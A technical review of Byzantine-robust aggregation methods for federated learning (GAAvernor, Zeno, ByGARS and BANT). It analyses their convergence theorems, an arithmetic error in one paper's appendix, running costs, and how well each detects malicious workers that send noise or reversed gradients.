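However, Algorithm 1 does not turn into Zeno when each block has one round. The credits for the first round of a block are carried over from the previous block as fixed numbers. The network produces its first new credits after that round, when the total is already complete. The total therefore doesn't depend on the network's weights, so its derivative with respect to them is zero and the network never learns. The server would keep using the credits of an untrained random network. Even in blocks of five rounds, the network sets the credits for only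 four rounds.

Zeno also acts on its separate scores in the same round, whereas GAA computes its derivative after the step and uses it to adjust the network for later rounds. The network that Pan and colleagues describe can't learn to run Zeno's test itself. Its inputs include the scoring loss but not the scoring gradient, and a layer that only takes weighted sums can't multiply one input by another, as an inner product requires. The network can learn fixed directions in which to look for good or bad updates and a lasting preference for some workers over others, so GAA's credits are more like a reputation than a test of the current update. *ByGARS* (2020) made the reputation explicit, and one of its two versions adds only an inner product to the usual computation.

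Zeno gives the workers it drops a credit of exactly zero, but GAA's softmax never reaches zero, so a worker with a credit of 0.001 that sends −20,000 still contributes −20 to the mixture. Pan and colleagues argue that GAA escapes the attack on fixed weights because its credits keep changing. Changing credits help only if the attacker can neither estimate its own credit nor send an enormous vector. A server could limit the damage by capping the length of each update, but Algorithm 1 doesn't do this.

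Another difference is that Zeno draws new scoring samples after the updates arrive, while GAA relies on attackers not finding out which samples it uses. Pan and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew the samples exactly could craft updates that earn GAA's full trust. They consider this unlikely because the server is secure and picks the samples at random.

Zeno has an advantage in these respects, but it requires the setting b. GAA doesn't require the number of malicious workers as an input, and if a worker's credit falls by mistake, it can recover later.

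### The two theorems

Both theorems compare the loss after t steps with the lowest possible loss. They rest on the following assumptions:

- The server is secure.
- At least one worker is never malicious.
- All workers draw their data independently from the same distribution D.
- The scoring samples come independently from a distribution P with a finite KL divergence from D. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.
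- The loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), its curvature is at most η, and its gradient is never longer than M. R is the greatest length that the parameter vector can have.

Theorem 1 applies when a fixed number q of the n workers are malicious. The gap is then less than

2RM/√((n − q)t) + SηR²/t + √2·‖f‖∞·√KL(P‖D) + O(e^−t)

where ‖f‖∞ is the largest value of the loss. The first term shrinks as the number of honest workers grows, so 15 honest workers need about a fifteenth as many steps as one. The third term doesn't shrink at all and is the price of scoring on data from the wrong distribution. If P equals D, it disappears and the loss converges to its minimum at a rate of 1/√t, which is the usual rate for training on noisy gradients.

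Theorem 2 applies when the number of malicious workers changes from round to round without ever reaching n. The gap is then less than

(2RM + M)/√t + SηR²/t + √2·‖f‖∞·√KL(P‖D)

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so neither theorem covers the models in the experiments, though Pan and colleagues say that quadratic approximations extend the results. A more serious gap is that neither bound has a term for the chance error of a small scoring set. According to the bounds, a single sample from the right distribution would be enough to lead to the global minimum. Xie and colleagues made a similar claim for Zeno, and the same objection applies. Theorem 2 also doesn't account for the time the network needs to learn good credits. The O(e^−t) term in Theorem 1 might cover this, but an exponential rate would be surprisingly fast for a network that starts from random weights and adjusts them only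 once every five rounds.

### An error in the numerical check

In Appendix A.4, Pan and colleagues insert measured values into Theorem 1 and compare the prediction with an actual training run. The task was to predict a health-care provider's type, one of ten, from descriptions of treatments. There were 50 workers, 35 of them malicious. The values are R = 11.05, M = 0.36, η = 0.50, S = 256, ‖f‖∞ = 0.23 and a KL divergence of 0.16, and the printed result is

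2.05/√t + 16.58/t + 0.13 + O(e^−t)

The first term is correct, because 2 × 11.05 × 0.36 is 7.96, and dividing by the square root of 15 gives 2.05. The second term is wrong, because S·η·R² is 256 × 0.50 × 122.1, or about 15,600, which is more than 900 times the printed 16.58. The printed value equals 1.5 × R, but nothing in the appendix explains a factor of 1.5.

A model that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. The second term drops below that level after eight steps with 16.58, but takes about 6,800 steps with 15,600. Until then, the theorem doesn't guarantee a loss better than guessing.

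The factor S itself may be the mistake. The appendix defines it as the number of samples in an honest worker's batch, while the assumptions and Algorithm 1 use the same letter for the size of the scoring set. (Ten scoring samples would make the term about 610.) Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014), the textbook whose conventions the appendix follows, has a bound of the same form for training with batches of m samples:

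2RM/√t + mηR²/t

There t counts gradients of single samples, and each step uses m of them. After k steps, t equals mk, so the second term is ηR²/k. Theorem 1 follows the same pattern if t counts the samples that each worker has processed. The second term would then be about 61/k after k steps, which falls below 2.30 after 27 steps. So the theorem may be correct in this respect and only its description of t wrong, but 16.58 is wrong under either reading.

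Other inputs are doubtful too. The appendix defines η by how fast the loss changes, but smoothness concerns how fast the gradient changes, so the measured 0.50 estimates the wrong quantity. R and M are averages over a training run, but the theorem requires upper limits. The value used for the largest loss, 0.23, is (ln 10)/10, a tenth of the loss of a model that merely guesses, and cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. Even replacing 0.23 with 2.30 would raise the third term from 0.13 to 1.30. Pan and colleagues find that the predicted curve roughly fits the observed one, but with so many errors in the inputs, the fit is not evidence for the theorem.

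### When malicious workers change roles

If a worker is honest in some rounds and malicious in others, the credit it earns by behaving well works against the server when it attacks. If the credits stay fixed while the roles change, the only safe choice is to give all the credit to a worker that never turns malicious. Pan and colleagues explain Theorem 2 by saying that GAA puts all its credit on one such worker, which reduces training to the single-machine case. The bound therefore does not improve with the number of workers.

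The guarantee is slightly worse than the one for a single honest machine. Bubeck's bound for one machine has 2RM/√t as its first term, and Theorem 2 adds M/√t to that, plus the error from the scoring distribution. With the health-care values, the first term is 8.3/√t for GAA and 8.0/√t for one machine. If workers never changed roles, the 15 honest ones would reduce the first term to 2.05/√t.

GAA could still be worth using if the server doesn't know which worker is always honest. But Pan and colleagues suggest that the server can guarantee an honest worker by simulating one on its own hardware, which requires enough data from the training distribution to compute honest gradients. A server with that data can train alone with at least as good a guarantee. If the server has only a few samples from a similar source, the simulated worker doesn't satisfy the assumptions, and the guarantee depends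 on an unidentified outside worker. GAA would be useful in this second case, because the outside worker has data that the server lacks.

In practice GAA may do better than Theorem 2 suggests. It receives each round's updates before it sets the credits, so it could in principle shift credit to the workers that are honest in that round, although a network without a hidden layer is poorly suited to this. An experiment could test whether GAA beats training on a single honest worker, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

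A stronger guarantee than Theorem 2 is possible when several workers stay honest throughout. In MeritFed's theorem, the error from noisy gradients is proportional to 1/G, where G is the number of workers whose data have the same distribution as the target's. With G = 15, this error is a fifteenth of a single machine's at the same step size. The guarantee doesn't require identifying these workers, and the others may send anything. In exchange, Tupitsa and colleagues' bound includes an extra error of 2δ/γ, where γ is the step size and δ is how far the chosen credits fall short of the best ones on the true loss. A scoring set of ten samples would probably make δ large, so their theorem accounts for the error from a small scoring set, while the GAA theorems do not.

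### Running time

Pan and colleagues timed 100 rounds of training with each rule. The table gives the times in seconds for the average, GAA, an approximate geometric median (which picks the update with the smallest total distance to the others) and Krum.

| Task | Workers | Average | GAA | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 6.32 | 8.14 | 15.85 | 15.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 116.85 | 129.50 | 118.73 | 118.69 |
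| Restaurant reviews | 10 | 1.45 | 2.40 | 1.76 | 1.85 |
| Health care | 50 | 8.77 | 11.15 | 17.70 | 18.57 |

GAA takes 11% to 66% longer than plain averaging. It is faster than Krum on two tasks and slower on the other two. Bulyan, a stricter variant of Krum, took 698 seconds on MNIST and 1,877 on the health-care task.

These figures understate the relative overhead of every defence, because Pan and colleagues simulated the workers one after another on a single computer. On CIFAR-10, a round with plain averaging took 1.17 seconds for 50 workers, or about 0.023 seconds per worker. GAA added 0.13 seconds to each round, while Krum added only about 0.02. If the workers had run in parallel and communication had taken no time, GAA would have made each round about six times as long instead of 11% longer. On a real network, communication would also take time, so GAA's relative overhead would be lower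 than that.

Memory is harder to account for. A layer that reads all n updates and returns n credits needs n²d weights, where d is the number of parameters in the model. For CIFAR-10 that is 28 billion weights, or about 112 gigabytes at four bytes each, far more than the two consumer graphics cards in the experiments could hold. Pan and colleagues list a memory requirement proportional to n² + nd, which is too small for such a layer. They also give the output size as d, although there are n credits. The program must therefore compress the updates or share weights in a way the paper doesn't describe, and anyone reproducing GAA would have to work out how.

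The timings also leave out the restarts. Algorithm 1 trains five models in succession and keeps only the last. If all five runs are equally long, the workers do five times as much computation as in ordinary training, and the malicious ones can practise their attacks in four full runs before the one that produces the final model.

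## How well GAAvernor identified malicious workers in its tests

Pan and colleagues judged GAA mainly by the accuracy of the trained models. They measured how well it detects malicious workers in just one experiment, on MNIST. GAA did well on both measures. But most of the tests used an attack that a server could probably also have spotted by checking the length of each update, so the results may not hold for subtler attacks.

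### The four systems and the main attack

| System | Task | Parameters | Workers | Rounds | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 25,450 | 50 | 5,000 | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of objects, 10 classes | 11,173,962 | 50 | 10,000 | not given |
| Yelp | Positive or negative restaurant reviews | 10,272 | 10 | 20,000 | 84.5% |
| Healthcare | Type of health-care provider, 10 classes | 33,130 | 50 | 40,000 | 73.1% |

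The CIFAR-10 model is ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the models for MNIST, Yelp and Healthcare are small networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, every worker has a copy of the same training set, so honest workers differ only in the samples they draw. On Yelp and Healthcare, each worker has 20,000 records from its own region. The Healthcare scoring samples come from Alaska, and with 50 workers for 50 states, one worker may well have records from Alaska too.

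In the main attack, a malicious worker draws each entry of its update from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.000002. The update is nominally random noise, but every entry is practically 0.5. On MNIST, such an update has a length of about 80, and the updates of two malicious workers are only about 0.0005 apart. On Healthcare, its length is 91, about 250 times the average length of 0.36 that Pan and colleagues measured for an honest worker's gradient.

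### Final accuracy

The main comparison used a fixed set of malicious workers, making up 20%, 50% or 70% of the total. The rival rules were plain averaging, the approximate geometric median, Krum, Bulyan and a brute-force search for the most compact group of updates. Pan and colleagues published the results as a bar chart and gave few exact figures:

- With 20% malicious workers, GAA and the robust rules all came close to the accuracy of training without an attack.
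- With 50%, the robust rules did no better than guessing on Yelp, while GAA reached over 80%.
- With 70%, the pattern was similar.

Some competing methods are missing from the chart. Brute force didn't finish within ten days on three of the four systems, and neither did Bulyan on CIFAR-10. Bulyan also needs at least 4m + 3 workers if m are malicious, so it can't run when half the workers are malicious. On Yelp, it can't run even when 20% are malicious, because that is two of ten workers and Bulyan would need eleven.

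All the robust rivals compare updates with one another, so their failure at 50% and 70% malicious workers follows from the majority limit. A comparison with Zeno would have been more informative because Zeno, like GAA, can cope with a malicious majority. Pan and colleagues pointed out that Zeno's inventors had used only one test system, but didn't run Zeno themselves.

High accuracy under this attack is still better evidence of detection than Zeno's high accuracy under flipped labels. On Healthcare, if the malicious workers together had just 0.4% of the credit, their part of the mixture would be as long as the honest part. A model can hardly train normally under those conditions, so GAA must have cut the malicious workers' credit almost to zero in the runs that went well.

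### The detection table

Pan and colleagues trained on MNIST with 15 or 35 malicious workers out of 50. After 10,000 rounds, the server flagged the K workers with the least credit, and the published figures are averages over 1,000 later rounds. The baseline, a version of the geometric median, repeatedly flags and removes the update with the largest total distance to the others until it has flagged K workers. Each cell in the table gives precision and then recall. The chance column gives the expected result of flagging K workers at random.

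| Malicious workers | K | GAA | Distance baseline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 99.7% / 6.65% | 100% / 6.67% | 30% / 2% |
| 15 | 5 | 99.7% / 33.2% | 100% / 33.3% | 30% / 10% |
| 15 | 15 | 99.8% / 99.8% | 100% / 100% | 30% / 30% |
| 35 | 1 | 99.9% / 2.85% | 0% / 0% | 70% / 2% |
| 35 | 10 | 99.9% / 28.5% | 0% / 0% | 70% / 20% |
| 35 | 35 | 99.9% / 99.9% | 57.1% / 57.1% | 70% / 70% |

Recall is low in some rows only because K is small. A server that flags one worker when 35 are malicious can find at most 1/35 of them, or 2.86%, so GAA's 2.85% is almost the maximum. When K equals the number of malicious workers, as in the last row, precision and recall are always equal because both divide the number of correct flags by the same total, so the 99.9% there is a single result.

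The baseline's 57.1% is worse than chance because the attack makes honest updates farther from the rest, in total, than malicious ones. Each honest update is about 80 away from each of the 35 malicious ones, for a total of about 2,800. Each malicious update is that far from only the 15 honest ones, for a total of about 1,200. The baseline therefore flags all 15 honest workers before any malicious one, so it scores zero at K = 1 and K = 10. At K = 35, the other 20 workers it flags are malicious, which gives 20/35, or 57.1%, the lowest score possible with only 15 honest workers to flag by mistake.

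The baseline separated the two groups perfectly but picked the wrong one. If the server had flagged the 35 workers with the smallest total distances, it would have been right every time. The baseline had no way to tell which group was honest, while GAA could tell from the scoring set. This is a real advantage, but choosing between two tight groups that lie far apart is much easier than ranking 50 workers whose updates overlap.

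The choice of K also helped GAA. In the two rows with near-perfect recall, Pan and colleagues set K to the true number of malicious workers, which the servers GAA is meant for don't know. If a server flags 35 workers when only 15 are malicious, its precision can't exceed 43%, and if it flags 15 when 35 are malicious, its recall can't exceed 43%. The credits may have a clear gap that would show a server how many workers to flag, but the paper doesn't give the credits for this experiment.

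The timing of the measurement also favored GAA. Pan and colleagues recommend detection as a way to remove malicious workers early and speed up training, but they measured it after 10,000 rounds, twice the length of the MNIST runs in the accuracy comparison. The 1,000 rounds of measurement also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would, because the same workers were malicious throughout and GAA carries its credits from round to round. Since all the workers shared one training set, the experiment doesn't show whether GAA would mistake an honest worker with unusual data for a malicious one.

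### Workers that change their behaviour

Pan and colleagues designed two attacks to make GAA assign credit to malicious workers. In one, 70% of the workers behave honestly for 1,000 rounds and then start sending noise. Accuracy did not dip on any of the four systems when the attack began. If the attackers had kept 70% of the credit, each round would have lowered every parameter by 0.0175, which would soon ruin a small network. GAA must therefore have cut their credit within a few rounds.

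However, GAA keeps its network and credits each time it restarts training, and Pan and colleagues don't report which of the five runs their curves show. In any run after the first, the network would already have been trained under the attack and might start by giving the malicious workers low credit. A fair test of whether GAA wrongly trusts attackers would use the first run, or attackers that had been honest in all the earlier runs.

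In the other attack, the attacker controls 49 of the 50 workers (nine of ten on Yelp). Every five rounds, each of these workers switches between honest and malicious behaviour with a probability of one half, so its past behaviour doesn't help predict what it will do next. In about half of the five-round periods, at least 25 of the 50 workers are malicious. On MNIST, GAA still reached an accuracy of about 90% on average, while models trained with the other rules ended far lower or stopped learning altogether.

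Further tests on Yelp and Healthcare varied how often workers switched roles and how many were malicious at the start. Most of the Yelp runs ended at about 83% accuracy, close to the 84.5% without an attack. In the weakest configuration that Pan and colleagues mention, workers never switched roles and up to 70% were malicious. Results there varied more between runs, and average accuracy was about 10% below the level without an attack. This is odd, because fixed roles should be the easiest case for an agent that learns which workers to trust, and Pan and colleagues generally found that attacks become more harmful as the attacker learns more about GAA.

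Two smaller experiments on MNIST show the credits directly. Each had ten workers, all of which switched between honest and malicious at regular intervals. When five were malicious at the start and the roles switched every 400 rounds, the credits followed the switches. In the other experiment, nine were malicious at the start and the roles switched every 1,000 rounds. GAA at first gave low credit to the only honest worker and corrected this only in the next cycle. Pan and colleagues nevertheless report good model performance in some cases with 90% malicious workers.

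### An unstable run and overlapping rewards

In one MNIST run with switching workers, where 26 of the 50 workers were malicious at the start, GAA failed to recognise the one worker that was always honest. The model's accuracy and the credits both fluctuated. Pan and colleagues repeated the experiments and saw this only on MNIST, where it was uncommon.

To look for the cause, the researchers trained with just two workers, one honest and one sending noise, and recorded the reward for each worker's update. This reward is the loss-decrease score of a single worker, so the experiment is the paper's only direct evidence of how well the score separates honest workers from malicious ones. On CIFAR-10, the malicious worker's reward was always zero, clearly different from the honest worker's. On MNIST, the two workers' rewards had similar distributions, with the malicious worker's only slightly more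 spread out.

The evidence is limited. Pan and colleagues collected rewards every 1,000 rounds during ten passes through the training data, or about 9,400 rounds on MNIST with batches of 64. If they took one value each time, each MNIST histogram contains fewer than ten values per worker.

They attribute this to MNIST being so easy that the model learns something even from false gradients. They note that the rival rules did slightly better than guessing on MNIST even with a malicious majority, which did not happen on the other systems. The form of the attack may also matter. This kind of classifier bases its predictions on the differences between its outputs. Adding the same number to every parameter of the last layer shifts all the outputs equally, so the noise does damage only in the earlier layers.

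The overlap is hard to reconcile with the detection table, because both results come from MNIST. If honest and malicious workers get similar scores, GAA must rely on something else to reach 99.9%. One possibility is that when the roles are fixed, a small average difference in reward can add up over 10,000 rounds.

Alternatively, the network may learn to recognise the noise itself. Its inputs include every update, and a weighted sum of an update's entries is enough to tell a vector of 0.5s from an honest gradient. Training would also strongly favour this, because when gradient descent adjusts the weights that connect an update V to its worker's credit, the network's output for the same update changes in proportion to ‖V‖². This squared length is about 6,400 for the noise on MNIST, compared with 1 for an honest gradient of length 1. In that case, the scores would only have to be right on average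 while the network learned, and the 99.9% would mostly reflect how easy this vector is to recognise.

This kind of recognition would also explain why switching roles usually does so little harm, because GAA could identify a malicious worker as soon as it sent the noise. A malicious update that resembled an honest gradient would be harder to recognise, and GAA would have to rely on the scores. Pan and colleagues acknowledge one such case, writing that overlapping rewards may weaken GAA against targeted attacks.

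### Attackers who know something about the scoring set

In a different set of tests on Yelp and Healthcare, the attacker knows which distribution the server's scoring samples come from, but not which samples it uses. A malicious worker then sends an update in the direction of

∇ℓ(x, D₀) − α·∇ℓ(x, D₁)

where ℓ is the loss, D₀ is the full pool of 1,000 records from which the server picked its samples, and D₁ is the worker's own training data. The server steps against the update, so the first part lowers the loss on D₀ and earns credit, while the second raises the loss on the training data. Pan and colleagues set α to 10. When they combined this attack with one on the learning of credits, GAA reached about 82% on Yelp and 65% on Healthcare. They call both results close to normal, but 65% is eight points below the accuracy without an attack.

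With α = 10, the attack is poorly disguised. If the two datasets are similar, both gradients are close to the same vector g, and the worker sends roughly g − 10g = −9g, a reversed gradient that also raises the loss on the scoring set. If the two gradients are equally long, the update lowers the loss on D₀ only when the cosine of the angle between them is below 0.1, which requires an angle above about 84°. This experiment is therefore closer to a test with reversed gradients than to one with a well-disguised attack. It is still useful because the paper has no separate test with reversed gradients, but it measures only accuracy.

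The attacker can also exploit classes that are missing from the scoring set. Pan and colleagues removed one to nine of the ten classes on Healthcare, and kept only positive or only negative reviews on Yelp. Malicious workers tried to raise the loss on the missing classes and lower it on the rest. The number of missing classes made little difference. With five missing, the Healthcare model reached about 75%, slightly more than the 73.1% without an attack, so differences of two points probably mean little in these experiments.

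The Yelp result is surprising at first, because a model that calls every review positive would do perfectly on a scoring set of positive reviews but get only half of the balanced test set right. GAA avoids this outcome partly because it can only mix the workers' updates, and honest workers train on both kinds of review. A mixture of mostly honest updates will teach the model about both, even if the scoring set covers only one. The good accuracy is therefore due in large part to the limit on the agent's actions, and it doesn't show that the scores ranked the workers correctly.

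The same caution applies to the tests that varied the size of the scoring set from one sample to 1,000. On Yelp with switching workers, final accuracy was close to normal even with a single sample, though training was slower and the results varied slightly more. A single review can hardly produce reliable scores in every round, so it seems more likely that GAA succeeded because the attack was crude and because it could learn over many rounds.

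Pan and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the exact scoring samples, though they concede that such an attacker would gain GAA's full trust. Workers may be able to learn about the samples even if the server is secure. They receive the new parameters in every round, and colluding workers also know their own updates, so they could estimate how much credit each of them got. If the server kept the same samples throughout, they could try different updates and gradually learn which ones earn more credit.

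### Later evidence

There appears to be no published independent re-test of GAA. Papers on related methods use other methods for comparison. *FedAA*, which also learns credits through reinforcement learning, was compared with plain averaging and methods such as Ditto in tests with reversed gradients. The comparison in *Bant* (2025), a paper on trust scores, covers attacks by 60% of the workers and includes Zeno, but not GAA. The missing details about GAA's network may have discouraged others from rebuilding it.

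The closest outside evidence comes from *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, in which Zeno failed completely against reversed gradients when it scored updates on ten samples. The paper attributes this to ten samples being too few to tell whether a noisy gradient has the right sign. GAA uses fewer than ten, so its reward in any single round should be at least as unreliable under this attack.

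GAA does not have to decide within one round, though, and the same paper shows how much using more rounds can help. The paper's own method adds up each worker's updates over many rounds and looks for workers whose totals drift away from a central value. Within 150 rounds, it caught every worker that sent reversed gradients. On CIFAR-10, the honest workers' totals were then at most 6.9 from the centre, while a malicious worker's could be more than 11 away. That method needs an honest majority to define the centre. GAA might be able to do the same with a malicious majority, because it uses its scoring set instead of a centre, but nobody seems to have published its precision and recall under reversed gradients.

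## ByGARS and BANT: trust scores carried from round to round

GAAvernor stores what it learns about the workers in the weights of a neural network, where it is hard to inspect. A server can instead keep a single number for each worker, a trust score, and update it after every round. The usual formula is an exponential average:

s_new = (1 − β)·s_old + β·r

Here r is the worker's score in the current round, and β is between zero and one. With β = 1, the server uses only the current round's score, as Zeno does. The smaller β is, the longer past scores affect the trust score.

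### What memory adds and what it costs

The table shows three workers over ten rounds, with β = 0.2 and a starting score of zero. Worker A is honest. Its one-round scores average 1 but vary a lot, as they would with a small scoring set. Worker B reverses its gradients, and its one-round scores average −1. Worker C is honest for six rounds and then reverses its gradients.

| Round | A, this round | A, average | B, this round | B, average | C, this round | C, average |
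|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.60 | −2 | −0.40 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.28 | 1 | −0.12 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.62 | −3 | −0.70 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.56 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.16 | −1 | −0.65 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.93 | 2 | −0.12 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.74 | −4 | −0.89 | −1 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.79 | −1 | −0.91 | −1 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.23 | 1 | −0.53 | −1 | −0.11 |
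| 10 | −1 | 0.79 | −3 | −1.03 | −1 | −0.29 |

A's one-round score is negative in three rounds, B's is positive in three, and B outranks A in rounds 2 and 5. The averages have the right sign in all ten rounds. In the long run, an exponential average multiplies the noise in a score by √(β/(2 − β)). For β = 0.2 that is one third, the same as for a plain average over nine rounds.

Averaging also delays the response to an attack. Worker C's average is still positive after two rounds of attack because it still includes C's earlier good behaviour. If a worker has a long honest record, its average is near 1 and turns negative only after the fourth attack. With β = 0.1, the average is less noisy but turns negative only after the seventh attack.

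Memory matters most against attacks that are too small to notice in one round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that any training method that uses no history will diverge under time-coupled attacks, in which malicious workers coordinate small false values across rounds. It proposes averaging each worker's updates over time, which cancels much of the honest workers' noise and reveals the attackers' consistent bias. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) averages reputations instead. With a fifth of the workers sending small deviations, it reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for Krum, though the two rules also differ in ways other than memory.

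The delay also appears in a test from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), which scores workers by the direction and size of their updates and uses an exponential average with a parameter of 0.9. A fifth of the workers began reversing their gradients in round 10, and the system took 15 to 20 rounds to identify them. Their scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, while honest workers' scores stayed above 0.85. Some attackers partly restored their scores around rounds 40 to 50 by behaving honestly for a while.

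In an on-off attack, the attacker alternates between good and bad behaviour. In a simulation from *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019), an attacker's trust fell quickly but climbed back to 0.8045 after four more tasks. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns of the same behaviour in federated learning. A server can make trust fall faster than it rises, but then noise will also push honest workers' scores down.

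### ByGARS: scores that can turn negative

Regatti, Chen and Gupta describe two methods in *ByGARS*. Both give each worker i a reputation score qᵢ, which starts at zero, and both use the scores directly as credits. In ByGARS, the server receives the updates Vᵢ and then does the following:

1. It takes a trial step on a copy of the model, x̂ = x − γ·Σqᵢ·Vᵢ.
2. It computes the gradient of the scoring loss L at x̂ and changes every score to qᵢ + αγ⟨Vᵢ, ∇L(x̂)⟩, where α sets how fast the scores move.
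3. It repeats these two steps k times (three in most experiments) and then takes the real step with the final scores.

Step 2 is gradient descent on the scoring loss, with the scores as the variables. The inner product also appears in GAAvernor's derivative, but ByGARS applies it directly to each worker's score, without going through a network.

The repeated gradient computations keep the workers waiting. ByGARS++ avoids this by taking the real step with the old scores and then updating each score once:

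qᵢ ← (1 − α)·qᵢ + α⟨Vᵢ, ∇L(x)⟩

This is the exponential average from the table, with α in place of β and the inner product as the one-round score. The server can compute it while the workers compute the next round's updates. The drawback is that an update doesn't affect the score used to weight it, so a worker with a good score can send anything and the server will apply it before the score changes.

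The scores can take any real value, and negative ones are central to the method. Suppose all eight workers reverse their gradients. For the loss x²/2 at x = 2, each sends −2, and the scoring gradient is 2, so every inner product is −4. With α = 0.1, all scores become −0.4. In the next round, the server sums eight terms of (−0.4)·(−2) to get 6.4, which has the correct sign. With γ = 0.1, the parameter moves from 2 to 1.36, whereas averaging would have moved it to 2.2.

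GAAvernor can't do this because its credits are never negative. It therefore needs at least one honest worker, while ByGARS needs only a worker whose updates are informative. The example also shows that the scores affect the step length, since they don't have to add up to one.

### The attack model and the convergence proof

The theory covers multiplicative noise. Each worker computes a genuine gradient on a random sample and multiplies it by a random number drawn each round from a fixed distribution with mean κ. An honest worker has κ = 1, a worker that reverses its gradients has κ = −1, and a worker whose updates average out to zero has κ = 0. At least one worker must have a nonzero κ.

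If F is the true loss, the expected inner product for worker i is κᵢ‖∇F(x)‖², so the worker's score tends towards that value. Multiplying the score by the worker's average update gives κᵢ²‖∇F(x)‖²·∇F(x). Since κᵢ² is positive whenever κᵢ is non-zero, every such worker helps on average. The first theorem builds on this idea to show that the expected inner product of the combined update and the true gradient is never negative.

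In this model, the score measures a worker's usefulness rather than its honesty. A malicious worker that triples its gradients has κ = 3 and gets three times the score of an honest worker. A malicious worker that always reverses its gradients gets a negative score, but it is as useful to the server as an honest worker.

The second theorem shows that ByGARS++ converges to the minimum with probability one when F is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The proof uses two timescales. Both α and γ shrink towards zero during training, but γ shrinks faster, so the scores eventually change much faster than the model. The proof can therefore treat the model as almost fixed when analysing the scores, and treat the scores as already settled at κᵢ‖∇F(x)‖² when analysing the model. Regatti and colleagues also assume that the parameters and scores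 stay bounded.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, and its equations suggest that convergence could be slow. Once the scores have settled, the model's parameters move at a speed proportional to the cube of the gradient's length. For the loss x²/2, each halving of the distance to the minimum takes four times as much total step size as the previous one. The experiments avoid this problem by rescaling all gradients to fixed lengths, which the theorem doesn't cover.

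The proof also assumes that the scoring gradient is correct on average in every round. A server that keeps drawing from the same 250 samples doesn't meet that condition exactly, because earlier draws have already influenced the model. The theorem guarantees convergence to the true minimum, but in practice the limited scoring set should leave some error.

### A worker that reacts to its score

The fixed distribution is the most restrictive assumption, because the convergence proof doesn't cover an attacker that changes its behavior in response to its score. In the 2021 workshop version of *ByGARS*, Regatti and colleagues concede that a smarter attacker could become honest once its score is sufficiently negative and turn malicious again when the score is positive.

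The damage depends on α. Suppose that the gradient g is the same in every round and has length one, that the scores have no noise, and that a worker can send only g or −g. An honest worker's score approaches 1, so it eventually contributes g per round. If an attacker sends −g when its score is positive and g when its score is negative, its score ends up alternating between α/(2 − α) and −α/(2 − α), and it contributes −gα/(2 − α) per round. For α = 0.2 this is about −0.11g, so it takes nine such attackers to cancel one honest worker. In the ByGARS++ experiments α started at 0.001, and at that value it would take about 2,000 attackers.

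Building up trust first doesn't help the attacker much either. Under ByGARS++ with these idealised gradients, worker C from the table would contribute a total of 2.31g in its six honest rounds and subtract 1.24g in the next three. By round 10 its score would be negative, so its reversed gradient would be useful again.

The calculation shows only that switching signs is a weak attack on its own. An attacker can do more damage by keeping its trust score high until the end of training and attacking then, when the model has little time to recover, or by using its trust to send an update that does harm the scoring set doesn't measure.

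### How ByGARS did with a majority of attackers

Regatti and colleagues trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with eight workers and 250 scoring samples. They compared both methods with the median, plain averaging and an ideal filter that averages only the honest updates and the server's own gradient. They did not test Zeno, because it needs an estimate of the number of malicious workers.

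With three or six malicious workers, both methods withstood reversed gradients, flipped labels, constant vectors and a negative multiple of the honest average. Their accuracy fell somewhat as the number of attackers rose, while the median failed once attackers were in the majority. When all eight workers reversed their gradients, both methods did about as well as they did with no attack. The ideal filter did worse because it had only the server's 250 samples to learn from when there were no honest workers.

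These comparisons are not entirely even, because Regatti and colleagues rescaled the workers' updates to length 1 for ByGARS, 2 for ByGARS++ and 5 for the other rules, and the scores also change the step length. They acknowledge that this may be why their methods sometimes beat the ideal filter. Rescaling also weakens attacks that rely on very long vectors.

Small deviations were harder to defend against. ByGARS withstood three attackers among eight workers on both datasets but lost some accuracy with four. ByGARS++ lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 with three attackers and failed on both datasets with four. Regatti and colleagues found that ByGARS gave all workers almost equal scores under this attack. They suggest that it did well because it was close to plain averaging, which also withstood three attackers. Its good accuracy therefore doesn't show that the scores identified the malicious workers.

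The best evidence that the scores separate honest workers from malicious ones comes from a mixed attack with one honest worker and seven malicious ones. Of the malicious workers, one sent random noise, two reversed their gradients, one multiplied its gradient by a random number, two flipped labels and one sent a constant vector. In plots for MNIST and an artificial regression task, the malicious workers' scores were close to zero or negative. A server could in principle have identified the honest worker by its clearly positive score.

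Flagging malicious workers with a fixed score threshold would work better with ByGARS than with ByGARS++. ByGARS scores settle at a fixed value, which is often not zero. ByGARS++ scores rise or fall at first but return to zero as training goes on, because gradient directions near the minimum are mostly noise. A threshold that works early in training would later flag honest workers too.

### BANT: a trust score and a test in every round

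Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, combine memory with a test of the current update. Their method is BANT, short for Byzantines Antidote. It uses a trial function f̂, which is the average loss on N samples that the server stores. In round t, worker i sends a gradient gᵢ and receives the loss-decrease score

θᵢ = f̂(x) − f̂(x − γgᵢ)

The server then does three things:

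1. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides each score by the total, so that the results add up to one.
2. It updates each trust score to ωᵢ = (1 − β)·ωᵢ + β·(worker i's share of the total). If no worker has a positive score, each one gets a share of 1/n.
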